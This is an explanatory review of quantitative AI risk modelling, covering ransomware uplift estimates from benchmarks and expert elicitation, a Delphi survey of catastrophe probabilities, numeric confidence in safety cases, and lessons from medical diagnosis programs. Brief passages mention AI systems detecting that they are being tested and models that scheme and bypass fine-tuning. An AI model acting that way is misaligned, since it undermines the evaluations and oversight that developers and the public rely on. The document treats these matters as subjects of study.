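The model published in full concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people with about $1 million. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through known flaws the companies have not yet fixed, steal data, encrypt the files, and demand money both to unlock the files and to keep the data secret. The model starts with a baseline in which AI gives the attackers no real help.

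No one publishes the number of such groups, so Murray and colleagues estimated it in steps. They assumed that 700 groups and individuals carry out attacks with rented ransomware, and that roughly 200 of these are ten-person groups. They then assumed that 40% of the ten-person groups target companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% get in through unfixed flaws, which leaves about ten groups. It was "rather unclear" from their sources how many groups both steal and encrypt data, so they took the most usable figure. For the attempts per year, a calculation from staff time gave 150, one from past successes gave 350, and one from how often a group needs a payout to stay motivated gave 400. They settled on 200.

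| Baseline factor | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding the valuable systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading through the network | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gathering data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
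| Keeping control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Getting the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Getting the victim to pay | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying the best estimates for each step from "getting in" to "encrypting the files" gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds technically. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would then carry out about 128 successful attacks a year, and about 38 victims would pay. The calculation of past attempts used a success rate of about 10%, so the parts of the model are only roughly consistent with each other.

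The table also shows which steps matter most. Among the technical steps, attackers fail most often at running their code, which suggests that better defences there would help more than better protection against data gathering. But the ranges are very wide. The chance of technical success would be 0.1% if every step from getting in to encrypting were at its low value, and 43% if every step were at its high value.

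### From benchmark scores to harm

To estimate how much AI adds to the baseline, Murray and colleagues needed a measurement of an AI system that experts could connect to each factor. They chose two *benchmarks*, standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each, ranging from easy to hard.

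They then asked experts to estimate the value of a given factor, supposing that criminals have full use of an AI system and that a particular task is the hardest it can reliably solve. "Reliably" means more than nine times out of ten. The answers link each level of ability to a level of risk, so anyone who tests a new system can look up the estimate without asking the experts again.

The experts followed IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a form of *expert elicitation*, which is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining probability judgments. Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within that range. Asking for the range and the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their answers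 and reasons in a workshop. In this study, "superforecasters", people with very good forecasting records, led the discussion. Afterwards each expert answers again alone, and the researchers combine these second answers.

The researchers combined the experts' ranges with a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round, the program picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. The losses from many rounds give an average and a spread. Drawing all the values in a round from the same expert keeps related opinions together, since an expert who expects AI to help a lot with one step may well expect it to help with others.

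Simulation is necessary because multiplying best guesses can give a misleading answer. Experts tend to report the value they think most likely, which can be well below the average when the range extends further above that value than below it. For quantities such as the number of groups, Murray and colleagues use a curve whose average is $(a + 4m + b)/6$, where $a$ and $b$ are the limits and $m$ is the most likely value. If the limits for the number of groups were 1 and 40 and the most likely value were 10, the average would be 13.5.

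### Human experts and language models

Only the small-company ransomware model used human experts to estimate the effect of AI. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each expert was asked for about 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten factors and five tasks per benchmark. For the other eight models, which cover threats such as phishing, data theft, attacks on infrastructure and espionage, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of experts. They gave it five invented professional backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. Other researchers have tried the same substitution for safety cases.

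The researchers ran the ransomware model with both human and language model estimates, so the two can be compared directly. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the total increase in risk based on the human estimates was in places more than ten times that based on the language model's. The human estimates were also so skewed that their average lay above the 75th percentile of the simulated results.

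Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth. The human experts disagreed widely, and one estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without noticing the baseline. The language model sometimes predicted that a system able to solve harder tasks would help criminals less, which makes no sense if the system can also solve all the easier ones.

With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine models. It fell below the baseline for espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason was that the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Another was that it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off a long upper end lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. A reader who saw only the final numbers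 could easily mistake this arithmetic effect for evidence that AI makes state espionage less dangerous.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. To test the human review of their baselines, they sent a specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified, and the specialist objected to all three. This suggests that review can catch gross errors, but they tested only one reviewer, and a planted mistake is easier to catch than a genuine estimate that is off by half.

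### What 272 experts believe

Another approach is to skip the stages and ask many experts about the final harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

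The study covered 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each kind of risk they knew about. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were. With "pragmatic" countermeasures, the average estimate stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

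| Risk, if nothing changes | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

These numbers are averages of belief, as Saeri and colleagues point out, and nobody has checked them against real frequencies. The study's range of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities describes only how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, all of whom could be far from the truth. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no tested forecasting record, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions of catastrophe have produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35%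 for a catastrophe by 2030.

Under this definition, two experts who both say 15% may have different events in mind, because a $100 billion loss spread over the world economy is very different from a million deaths. During testing, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The experts also had to imagine the "pragmatic" countermeasures from a one-sentence description, so the drop between the two scenarios is hard to interpret.

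Readers also can't add the figures up to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. The five in the table sum to about 90%, which would be that chance only if no two catastrophes could happen together. If the five were independent, the chance would be about 63%. If the less likely catastrophes happened only when the most likely one did, it would be 21.5%. The risks clearly overlap, since an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer it.

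### What still stands in the way

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed the obstacles to such modelling. Malcolm Murray and other supporters of quantitative models co-wrote the report, so its list of problems comes largely from people who want the method to succeed.

The most practical problem is the shortage of qualified people. Estimating how AI changes a cyberattack takes deep knowledge of both AI and cyberattacks, which few people have. Murray and colleagues found that a single model could take up to a month of part-time work from each expert. Good general forecasters might fill some of the gap, but it is unclear how well they would do on technical questions. Language models are cheap and fast, but using them to estimate the dangers of language models is circular, because they could share the blind spots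 of the systems they are judging.

Benchmarks are weak proxies for what criminals can do. According to Jackson and colleagues, a high score shows that an ability exists, but not how likely people are to use it or how much harm they would cause. Systems may also detect that they are being tested, and a benchmark stops being informative once the best systems solve nearly all of it. Neither benchmark in the ransomware model includes negotiating with a victim, although the attackers' income depends on it.

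Most models also treat their factors as independent, which is rarely true. For example, a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Five factors have ten possible links between pairs and ten factors have 45, so describing them all quickly becomes impractical. Murray and colleagues admit that they ignore the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals.

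Damage is harder to estimate because it is often *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. If 99 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $100 million, the average is about $1.1 million, eleven times the cost of a typical attack. An expert who thinks only about typical attacks will miss most of the damage. Murray and colleagues asked experts for ranges around the average, but they say such ranges capture extremes poorly and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a certain amount, instead of the average loss.

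No selection of scenarios can cover every danger either, so workshop participants suggested that many current models may give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound above the threshold gives the decision-maker good reason to refuse, but one below the threshold doesn't show that the system is safe. The ransomware model also has errors that overstate the risk, because it assumes that criminals get past all of an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve.

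### What a number allows, and what it hides

The main advantage of a number is that people can calculate with it. If the hospital's risk were 0.1% per run and the nights were independent, running the clean-up every night for a year would carry a 31% chance of at least one harmful run. There is no rule for calculating the risk over a year from a judgment that harm on one night is "plausible". Numbers also help people weigh trade-offs, such as whether a rehearsal is worth doing. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that scenarios can't support such trade-offs without estimates, and that estimates alone give an incomplete picture.

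Regulators can also enforce a numerical limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Numerical predictions also make errors easier to detect. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the recorded losses don't change, someone should re-examine the model. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to refute. Checking predictions this way requires good records, which are lacking for cybercrime because victims often hide attacks and reports rarely include whether the attackers used AI.

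A single number hides the reasoning behind it. "About ten groups" rests on a string of assumptions, at least one of which was close to a guess, though it looks like a count. The modellers respond by publishing all of their assumptions. Anyone who doubts the 40% for groups that both steal and encrypt can replace it with 80% and see the number of groups double, whereas a critic of a verbal judgment often can't tell which step to dispute. This is a good response, but it depends on people reading a very long technical appendix.

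A number can also fail to show how little evidence supports it. A risk of 0.1% might come from a hundred thousand live runs or from one engineer's hunch. The modellers answer that a range shows the difference, and it does help as long as the people who supply it know how unsure they are. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The link was strong for some experts (a correlation of 0.8) and almost absent for others (0.08).

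Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models built on different assumptions and looking for results they share. Two models might give very different yearly losses but still show that the same countermeasure would help most, which may be enough for deciding how to spend a limited budget. The hospital's question is harder because it has to know whether the risk is above or below 0.2%, and a shared ranking of countermeasures isn't enough to determine that.

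## Putting numbers on a safety argument

Since the 1990s, safety engineers have tried to put numbers on safety cases by estimating how confident they are in each part of the argument, then calculating how confident they should be in the top claim. The result measures confidence in that claim, not the probability of harm. A critic can still trace a low figure to the step that caused it, and a manager can compare the figure with a target.

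### Seven parts of a cyber-misuse case

Barrett and colleagues tried the calculation on a fragment of a hypothetical safety case about new kinds of cyberattack. The fragment's main claim is that the developer would detect such an attack and take its AI model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days of that, and the developer switches the model off within one day of finding that the case no longer holds.

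Each smaller claim rests on evidence and on a *side-claim*, a condition that must hold for the evidence to count. For the last claim, the evidence is a successful rehearsal of the emergency procedure, and the side-claim is that the rehearsal resembled real conditions. Another side-claim, that the three steps follow each other without delay, applies to the whole fragment. That makes seven figures to estimate, three for how well the evidence supports each claim and four for the side-claims.

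All seven parts must be true for the argument to work. If they are independent, the confidence in the conclusion is their product. With 99.3% confidence in each part, this gives

$$0.993^7 \approx 95.2\%$$

A more cautious method, the *sum of doubts*, adds up the chances that each part is false:

$$1 - 7 \times 0.007 = 95.1\%$$

With either method, 95% confidence in the top-level claim requires about 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to achieve for any of the claims in the fragment, and 95% may still be too low for a dangerous system.

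Adding up the doubts gives the lowest confidence in the conclusion that is consistent with the seven figures. The sum is exact when no two parts can be false together. Barrett and colleagues say it is exact when the doubts are independent, but in that case the confidences should be multiplied instead. Confidence is highest if all the doubts coincide. For example, one overworked team might be responsible for monitoring, revision and switching off, and all seven parts might fail if that team failed. Confidence in the conclusion would then be 99.3%. The remaining doubt is therefore between 0.7% and 4.9%, depending on how the parts are related.

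The relationship matters even more when confidence is lower, as in the illustrative figures that Barrett and colleagues use.

| Step | Evidence supports the claim | Side-claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the attack | 60% | 80% |
| Revising the safety case | 90% | 90% |
| Switching the model off | 80% | 70% |
| No delay between steps | – | 80% |

The product of these seven figures is 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero. If the doubts overlapped as much as possible, the confidence would be 60%, the lowest of the seven figures.

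Complete safety cases are much larger. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) found an average of 110 pieces of evidence per case in six published cases. If each piece deserved 99.3% confidence and nothing else were in doubt, multiplying the confidences would give 46%, and adding up the doubts would leave 23%. Both methods also penalize thoroughness, because stating an assumption that a careless author would have left out always lowers the total.

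### A panel of language models

Someone has to supply the figures in a safety argument, and some of them are forecasts, such as how likely executives are to actually switch off a profitable model. Barrett and colleagues tried a Delphi procedure for these forecasts, with language models in place of experts, partly because they had no time to recruit people.

The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have long surpassed. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a technology futurist. In each round, it received a description of the event and replied with a probability. After the first round, it also received a summary of the panel's earlier answers. The researchers made the model's answers more random so that the copies would disagree. The process ended when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points,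 or after five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that favoured the copies whose answers had varied least between rounds, whether because they were well informed or because they failed to respond to the other answers.

To validate the procedure, the panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions dated from after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have learned the answers. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and was better calibrated, even though the humans' final forecasts could draw on six months or more of later news. When the copies disagreed more, they tended to be wrong more often, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.053). Good calibration is encouraging but does not guarantee good discrimination.

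Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters from a published cyber-misuse template. Seven received probabilities between 62% and 73%.

| Doubt about the safety case | Panel's probability that it is justified |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
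| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% |

Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation for each doubt was only 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues see this reproducibility as a major advantage over human judgment, but reproducible figures can still be inaccurate.

The questions are also much vaguer than those used for validation. A Metaculus question has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has neither, and the word "may" makes it almost impossible for the statement to be false. Success on Metaculus questions is therefore weak evidence of success on statements like this one. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, with or without help from language models.

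### Soundness first, then numbers

Barrett and colleagues doubted that a complete case could earn a credible high number, but they concluded that estimating can improve the argument. This is their judgment from doing the exercise, and they did not compare cases written with and without estimates. Their conclusion is plausible, because anyone who has to put a figure on the rehearsal's side-claim must ask whether executives would follow the procedure when it was costing them money.

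The figures can also help a team decide which doubt to investigate first. Suppose that resolving a doubt about monitoring would raise the 60% in the table to 85%, while resolving a doubt about the switch-off would raise the 80% to 90%. The first change would raise the product from 17% to 25%, and the second would raise it to 20%. The team should investigate monitoring first unless that would take much more work. It can trust this ranking more than the 17% because the ranking doesn't depend on the other five figures, which multiply both results equally.

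Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give numbers a similar role. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound, with good evidence and valid steps, and deal with every defeater. They estimate confidence only after this, mainly to find where the argument is weakest and whether more evidence is worth gathering. The standard for aircraft software, for example, has five levels of rigour, depending on how dangerous a failure would be. The argument must be sound at every level, but at the lower levels engineers can accept weaker evidence, and estimates can help them choose where.

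Bloomfield and Rushby also want reviewers to ask how much a piece of evidence has changed their minds, since they may have been almost as confident without it. In one of their examples, which uses invented figures, software that passes its tests has a 99.5% probability of being correct. The tests are still poor evidence, because by the same figures the probability was already 98.5% before any testing, and incorrect software would pass a third of the time.

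### Keeping "no evidence" apart from "evidence against"

A single probability can't show whether doubt comes from bad results or from no results. One reviewer might give a 50% chance that a hospital can restore its database in two hours because nobody has ever tried. Another might say 50% because half of twenty attempts succeeded. *Belief functions*, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, distinguish these two cases.

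For a simple claim, the reviewer divides a total weight of 1 into three shares: true, false and undecided. *Belief* in the claim is the first share. Its *plausibility* is 1 minus the second share and measures how far the evidence allows the claim to be true. The figures below are illustrative.

| Evidence that staff can restore the database in time | True | False | Undecided | Belief | Plausibility |
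|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tried | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| About half of many attempts succeeded | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Nearly every attempt failed | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In the first row, the gap between belief and plausibility includes every possible threshold, so the hospital can't decide without making another assumption or trying to restore a backup. In the last row, the hospital has good reason not to rely on the backups.

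Dempster also proposed a rule for combining independent sources. Suppose an engineering analysis gives a claim shares of 0.7 true, 0.1 false and 0.2 undecided, while testing gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Multiplying the shares in pairs gives 0.66 for the combinations that support the claim (both true, or one true and the other undecided). Another 0.19 belongs to contradictions, where one source supports the claim and the other opposes it. The rule discards the contradictions and rescales the rest, so belief in the claim becomes

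$$\frac{0.66}{1 - 0.19} \approx 0.815$$

Two moderately good sources have together produced a stronger case than either alone. But a safety reviewer would usually want to know why the sources disagreed before discarding the disagreement. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the method is not yet settled. They think belief functions can be useful for judging evidence but are poorly suited to the logical steps between claims.

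### The NASA review

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed twelve such techniques for NASA. Six used belief functions or related methods. Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities from a diagram of how claims depend on each other, and one used weighted averages.

They found very little evidence that any of the techniques worked. Most of the papers that proposed them offered only an example with a plausible answer. One reported an experiment with 31 students, but it used the students' answers both to set up the technique and to test it. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not measure accuracy itself.

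Graydon and Holloway then altered the published examples to see whether the answers stayed sensible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the example for the third didn't allow a fair test.

One counterexample concerns a technique by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues that uses belief functions. The top claim is that engineers have dealt adequately with all the identified hazards, of which there are 21 in the altered version. A mathematical proof covers each of the first 20, with a belief of 0.8. The last has the engineering analysis and testing described above, with a combined belief of 0.815. The technique averages them:

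$$\frac{20 \times 0.8 + 0.815}{21} \approx 0.801$$

Now suppose that somebody entered the wrong assumptions into the software that checked the proof for hazard 20. The proof doesn't show what it was meant to show, and the belief for that hazard falls to 0.05. The new average is

$$\frac{19 \times 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815}{21} \approx 0.765$$

The score has barely changed, and the technique still rates the argument acceptable. An official who looked only at the score could approve a system with an uncontrolled hazard. An average is the wrong measure for a claim about *all* the hazards, because confidence in such a claim can't reasonably exceed confidence in its weakest part, which is 0.05 here. The average comes closer to measuring how many of the hazards the engineers have dealt with.

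Another technique had the opposite fault because it multiplied beliefs. Reviewers could have at least high confidence that each of 20 hazards was controlled and still end up with "very low confidence" in the system. With a third technique, based on a Bayesian network, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4% when confidence that the hazard list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%.

A fourth technique uses a questionnaire about the people who compile and check a list of hazards. One question is whether there is information on their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence. For them the answer to that question is yes, and the technique rates their work very highly.

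Until there is strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy, Graydon and Holloway see no plausible justification for relying on these techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy. They put the burden of proof on the techniques' supporters. They don't claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong, and they accept that an imperfect technique could still be better than the alternatives on average.

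### Replies and repairs

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using Assurance 2.0 would never get to the calculation in the case of the faulty proof, because they would reject the claim about hazard 20 as unsupported, and the claims that depend on it would fail too. This is a good answer when reviewers have found the flaw. When they are only fairly sure of a claim, they still face a hard yes-or-no judgment, and Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 sets no general threshold for how strong the evidence must be.

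Requiring soundness first is particularly demanding for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that very high confidence in a system requires thoroughly understanding how it works inside, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They prefer to surround the AI with simpler components that limit what it can do. The hospital could more easily justify confidence in a small program that blocks mass deletions than in the agent itself.

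Graydon and Holloway also objected that the result can depend on how an author divides up the hazards. The average of two claims at 95% and 50% is 72.5%, but if the author splits the first into ten claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because a good argument has natural divisions. A better answer is to weight the claims, so that the ten new ones share the weight of the old one and the average stays at 72.5%.

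By the end of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because neither accounts for why an argument has several branches. They now choose a formula based on how the claims fit together. The table shows the results of their formulas for three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
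|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their doubts never overlap | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each step depends on the ones before it | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
| They support the same conclusion, and the strongest covers everything the others do | Highest figure | 90% |
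| They support the same conclusion, and their doubts are independent | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidence levels for the later steps if the earlier ones succeed. The cyber-misuse fragment belongs in this row, so multiplication was the right method. The hospital's estimate of harm resembles the last row, because harm occurs only if all three stages go wrong.

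The new formulas are more sensible, but they make the answer depend heavily on which row the reviewer chooses. They can also give odd results. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and a separate analysis gives 90%. If their doubts are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are different enough, and get 89.5%. This is lower than the figure for testing alone, even though the added evidence supports the claim. Their own formula for methods that overlap completely gives 95%, so the combined figure should not be lower than that.

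Bloomfield and Rushby support their formulas with derivations and invented examples, not trials with reviewers. Many practitioners will need more convincing. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

The extra work is another obstacle. Diemert and Weber estimate that assessing an argument with about 350 parts would take 13 hours with Certus, 14 with a Bayesian network and 26 with belief functions. These figures come from assumed times, including five minutes for each judgment about a piece of evidence. The argument has 132 pieces of evidence, so judging them takes up 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. An hour per judgment seems more realistic for a question about how executives would behave in a crisis, and at that rate the evidence would take 132 hours.

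Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests that would be more informative than further worked examples. Different reviewers should reach similar figures for the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should receive similar figures, and systems assigned higher confidence should have fewer accidents. The last test would be the most convincing, but it needs a long record of safety cases and accidents. Compiling that record would be difficult even in established industries, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

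## What medical decision support found

Medicine has more of the records needed for such tests. Many patients share the same few conditions, and later examinations often establish what was wrong with them. Researchers can therefore use the same cases to test a program that weighs reasons and one that calculates probabilities, and count each program's mistakes.

Researchers in medical decision support have compared programs on their accuracy and on how well they help doctors choose. Programs that weigh reasons roughly often reach the same diagnosis as programs that calculate exact probabilities. But doctors make much better choices with some kinds of output than with others, even when the underlying assessments agree.

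### Rules against Bayes' theorem

The usual numerical method is Bayes' theorem. The program starts with how common each disease is, then multiplies by how often each of the patient's symptoms occurs in people with that disease:

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{symptoms}) \propto P(\text{disease}) \times P(\text{symptom}_1 \mid \text{disease}) \times P(\text{symptom}_2 \mid \text{disease}) \times \dots$$

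Dividing each product by the total for all the diseases gives probabilities that add up to 1. The multiplication assumes that the symptoms are independent among people with the same disease.

In 1980, Fox, Barber and Bardhan compared this method with a set of rules, using patients whom doctors had reliably diagnosed with one of five stomach and bowel conditions. A typical rule was that an elderly patient who has lost weight may have cancer. The rules contained no figures for how often symptoms and diseases occur together. *Qualitative frameworks for decision support* (Fox and Krause, 1992) reports that both programs were right about 70% of the time. The probabilistic program should have had an advantage, because its probabilities came from the patient database itself.

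However, two programs that each diagnose 70% of patients correctly may fail on different patients, and missing a cancer is worse than missing an ulcer. Fox and Krause also had an interest in the result, since they were building argument-based systems and wanted to show that other researchers had overstated the need for precision. They cite a 1990 experiment by O'Neil and Glowinski with a similar result, in which a rule that gave every sign the same weight was as good as an exact calculation at identifying patients who had had a heart attack.

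### When the way of combining matters

The method of combining the evidence still matters. Pathfinder, a Stanford program for examining lymph nodes, distinguishes 24 benign diseases and 27 lymphomas by more than 100 features visible under a microscope and about 30 other clues. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman 2013, first presented in 1988) tested three ways of combining these clues. All three used the same probabilities from one expert, so the experiment doesn't compare numbers with words.

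One method was Bayes' theorem as above. Another was a version that works with odds and resembles the certainty factors in MYCIN. The third, loosely inspired by belief functions, took the probability of a disease given each finding alone as that finding's support, $s$, and combined the findings as

$$1 - (1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)\dots$$

This is Bernoulli's rule, which Fox and colleagues used to combine arguments on the same side. They totalled the arguments against a claim separately, but Pathfinder's third method left them out. Suppose one finding supports a disease with strength 0.6 and the next rules it out completely. The second finding adds no support, so the belief stays at $1 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.6$, whereas Bayes' theorem would reduce it to zero.

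Heckerman randomly selected 26 cases, each with a different diagnosis, from those that other pathologists had referred to the expert. A trainee listed what was visible under the microscope. The expert gave his own probabilities based on the trainee's list, then rated the three programs' answers from 0 to 10 without being told which program had produced each one. Heckerman dropped two cases in which the expert found the list confusing and two of the programs gave every disease a probability of zero.

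Some misdiagnoses do far more harm than others. If Hodgkin's disease is mistaken for a viral infection, the patient's chance of a cure may fall from 90% to below 20%, whereas a patient whose viral infection is mistaken for cat-scratch disease only takes unnecessary antibiotics. The expert therefore valued each possible mistake by the risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to avoid it. The unit was the *micromort*, a one-in-a-million chance of death, and he valued each micromort at $10. He would pay $100 to avoid the antibiotics, so they counted as 10 micromorts.

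| Method | Expert's rating (0–10) | Same diagnosis as the expert's best choice | Average loss from misdiagnosis, in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 8.5 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Odds version | 7.3 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Support only | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 |

Using the third method instead of Bayes' theorem was as bad for the average patient as an extra 1% risk of death. Heckerman suspects that most of this harm arose because the method ignored evidence against a disease. The method also recounted how common a disease was with every new finding. The expert preferred Bayes' theorem to the odds version, though the statistical evidence for this was weak (p = 0.07), and the preference made no difference to the losses.

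These results measure agreement with one expert, because his probabilities and values defined the best choice in each case. Valuing the mistakes took him about 20 hours. Halfway through, he said, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" and changed his ranking of the diseases. This is only one person's experience, but it fits Barrett and colleagues' impression that putting figures on a safety case improves the thinking behind it.

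### How rough the probabilities can be

If exact probabilities are hard to get, it helps to know how much accuracy a program loses with poor ones. In the 1996 paper *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) deliberately made the probabilities less accurate in three networks for liver and bile disease, the largest with 245 linked items. Each network contained probabilities for how common a disease is, how often it causes a finding, and how often the finding appears without any of the listed diseases.

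The damage was severe even at the lowest of three noise levels, where a typical error would turn a probability of 80% into 29% or 98%. At the middle level, it would turn 80% into 4% or 99.8%. The researchers made 270 damaged networks and ran all their test cases through each one. They had generated the cases from the original, full network, and revealed the findings in five stages, from the patient's complaints to biopsy results. The score was the average probability that a network gave to the truth, whether the disease was present or absent.

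With all the findings and no noise, the networks gave the truth an average probability of 97.8%. Noise lowered the scores only modestly, except at the highest level. *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996) reports further tests with similar results. Even extreme changes to how the program turned an expert's verbal frequencies into numbers had modest effects. Reducing "absent, mild, moderate, severe" to "absent, present" had no significant effect. Including patients with diseases missing from the network lowered the scores modestly.

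Henrion and colleagues conclude that listing the right diseases, findings and connections matters much more than measuring the connections precisely. This favours argument-based methods, where most of the effort goes into that structure. But noise in the estimates of how often diseases cause findings led the networks to miss diseases, and noise in the estimates of how often findings appear without a disease causing them led to false alarms. A safety reviewer would worry more about misses than about false alarms.

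### Why a ranking survives, and when it doesn't

Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, A or B, which are equally common. Three independent findings are each four times as frequent in A as in B, so the odds in favour of A are $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ to 1. If the expert who supplied the figures thought each finding was only twice as frequent in A, the program would calculate odds of 8 to 1. The result would still strongly favour A, even though each of the expert's figures was half the true value.

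The probability of B, however, has risen from 1.5% to 11%. If B is a dangerous disease and the doctor orders a biopsy whenever its probability exceeds 5%, the error changes the decision. Errors in the probabilities do not matter for a ranking if the order stays correct, but they do matter for a decision based on a threshold if they move a probability across it. The hospital's decision also depends on a threshold.

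The scoring in the noise experiments also hides errors. In an example from Henrion and colleagues, each patient in a group has a 70% chance of a disease. One program always gives 70%. Another gives 100% for a random half of the patients and 40% for the rest. Both assign the correct answer an average probability of 0.58 (the paper prints 0.56, an addition error), so Henrion and colleagues treat them as equally good and argue that random noise of this kind should not matter.

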